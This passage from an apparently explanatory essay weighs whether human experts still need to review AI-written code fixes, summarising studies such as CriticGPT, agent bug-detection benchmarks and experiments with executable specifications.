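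The result doesn't depend entirely on the artificial reward. When the researchers repeated the experiment with questions about long texts and a reward based on real people's preferences between chatbot answers, false acceptance rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. But these evaluators judged answers to reading questions in three minutes, which is very different from reviewing code.

Maintainers may also overlook errors in ordinary work. While preparing FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition checked the solutions that projects had adopted and often found subtle cases they didn't handle. An agent found a security vulnerability in one solution, and Cognition reported it to the project after a person confirmed it. The benchmark's final solution differs from the project's own in 80% of the tasks, though some may differ for reasons other than errors. These findings suggest that reviewers with 40 hours per task find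 faults that maintainers with a normal workload miss.

### Help from a model that reviews

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's attempt to improve human code review by giving reviewers a model's criticisms. The researchers needed code with known errors to train the critic, so they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and describe each one. Contractors then rated critiques of the altered programs, and the researchers used the ratings to train CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4.

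CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human contractors did. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to their limited knowledge of particular libraries, and lastly to the difficulty of some bugs. They expected that some people could beat the model.

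Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as the model did alone. They often deleted comments and less often added any. They found little that the model had missed and helped mostly by removing false alarms, so the joint reviews contained fewer invented bugs than the model's own. In the later experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers gained even less from GPT-4's review.

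Models have since become much better reviewers. Yang and colleagues tested agents on 1,000 known bugs. Human reviewers had pointed out half of them before the change was merged, and the other half had got past review and were discovered later. The agents didn't know that the changes contained bugs. The best agent, using Claude Opus 5, identified 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed, for about $3 and ten minutes per change.

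Part of the improvement during 2026 came from writing longer reviews. These figures average the two kinds of bug:

| | Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Claude Opus 5 (July) |
|---|---|---|
| Comments per review | 2.3 | 6.3 |
| Bug named in the first comment | 36% | 42% |
| Bug named in the first five comments | 48% | 72% |

Someone still has to read those six comments and decide which matter. Every change in the benchmark contained a bug, so the results don't show how often an agent flags sound code, and d′ can't be calculated without that rate. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* describes one false alarm, in which models reported several kinds of vulnerability in a harmless line that wrote to an error log.

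Yang and colleagues also report that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, compared with 50% for people alone. Both figures depend on how they chose the bugs. People had caught half of them, and the agent found 64.2% of the rest, which adds 32.1 percentage points. The combined figure assumes that people would still catch the same bugs if they had the agent's comments. Tufano's finding that developers searched less of the code when they had a machine's review is a reason to doubt this.

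After adjusting for size and other differences, the agents' odds of finding a bug were about half as high when the change was itself a bug fix as when it was a new feature. Yang and colleagues suggest that agents focus on whether the fix works and pay less attention to what else it breaks, which would be a serious weakness in a reviewer of machine-generated fixes. On two large private codebases at one company, detection fell by up to 25.5 points. Bugs there more often depended on knowledge that wasn't in the changed lines.

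Agents opened the file that contained the bug in 95.6% of runs, but correctly said what was wrong in only 56.2%. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment and the change's description both stated what the code was meant to do. People make the same mistake when they trust an explanation, so a second reviewer, whether a person or a model, may add little if they read the same description.

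### Should experts still read the fixes?

The invented example gives some support to the view that better models make expert review less necessary. If an agent that catches 72% of errors checked the newer model's 100 wrong fixes, 28 would remain. Even if the human reviewers approved all 28, fewer wrong fixes would get in than the 60 that human review alone let through. Bun also shows that a team can ship a million machine-written lines without reading them all. Sumner reports that Claude Code has run on the new version since June and that users barely noticed the change.

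This argument is weakened by its reliance on measurements from favourable conditions. Bun had the old program and an exceptionally thorough test suite to check against. The 72% was measured on bugs in popular public projects. If it fell by the full 25.5 points on private code, about 54 wrong fixes would remain, hardly fewer than with the human reviewers. An agent may also miss the errors that a similar model is most likely to make. Yang and colleagues themselves would let agents work without human review only on narrow changes where a mistake would do little harm.

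McAleese and colleagues were more pessimistic, predicting in 2024 that models would soon reach the point where "even seasoned experts are unable to reliably assess" their work. If they are right, choosing more experienced reviewers only delays the problem. Wen's experiment is consistent with this view, and so is Kaufman's, in which programmers failed to recognise half of the wrong assertions.

But neither experiment tested seasoned experts with plenty of time. People also seem able to understand the errors in recent models' fixes once they look in the right place, such as a second location that needs the same repair. FrontierCode's maintainers could specify in advance what a good solution needed, even for tasks on which the best models score under 50%, but they spent 40 hours on each task. An ordinary reviewer with 20 minutes may approve a wrong fix that they would reject after a day's work.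 For now, reviewers seem to lack time more than ability, though this could change as models take on harder problems.

A third proposal is for experts to check what the program should do and for machines to check whether the program does it. Zietsman recommends writing requirements as executable specifications, which are short scenarios that a computer can run as tests. Models would then review only what the specifications can't cover, such as the program's overall structure. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* proposes a less drastic change, in which reviewers supervise specialised agents and still make the decisions at a few fixed points.

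Zietsman's small experiments show why specifications might help. In one, a function calculated how much reserve fuel an aircraft must carry, and a planted bug swapped the 30 minutes required for jets with the 45 required for piston aircraft. All five of Claude's reviews gave the swapped values as the correct rule, while Google's Gemini found the bug every time. All four models Zietsman tried missed a violation of a rule about which medical codes can be a patient's main diagnosis. Another reviewer from the same family of models wouldn't help with such errors, but a scenario that gave the required fuel for a jet would help.

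The scenarios caught every bug, but Zietsman acknowledges writing them to target known bugs. In practice, somebody has to think of the right case beforehand. If nobody remembers that old accounts contain capital letters, the specification for a login function will omit them just as the tests did, and a proof would show only that the program meets an incomplete specification. People also find specifications hard to judge. The assertions that Kaufman's programmers often misjudged were specifications of this kind.

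An expert may accomplish more in an hour spent on a specification than in an hour spent on code, because the specification is shorter and stays useful for every later fix. But the work would often require a different expert, since someone who has written Python for twenty years won't necessarily know how much fuel a jet must carry.
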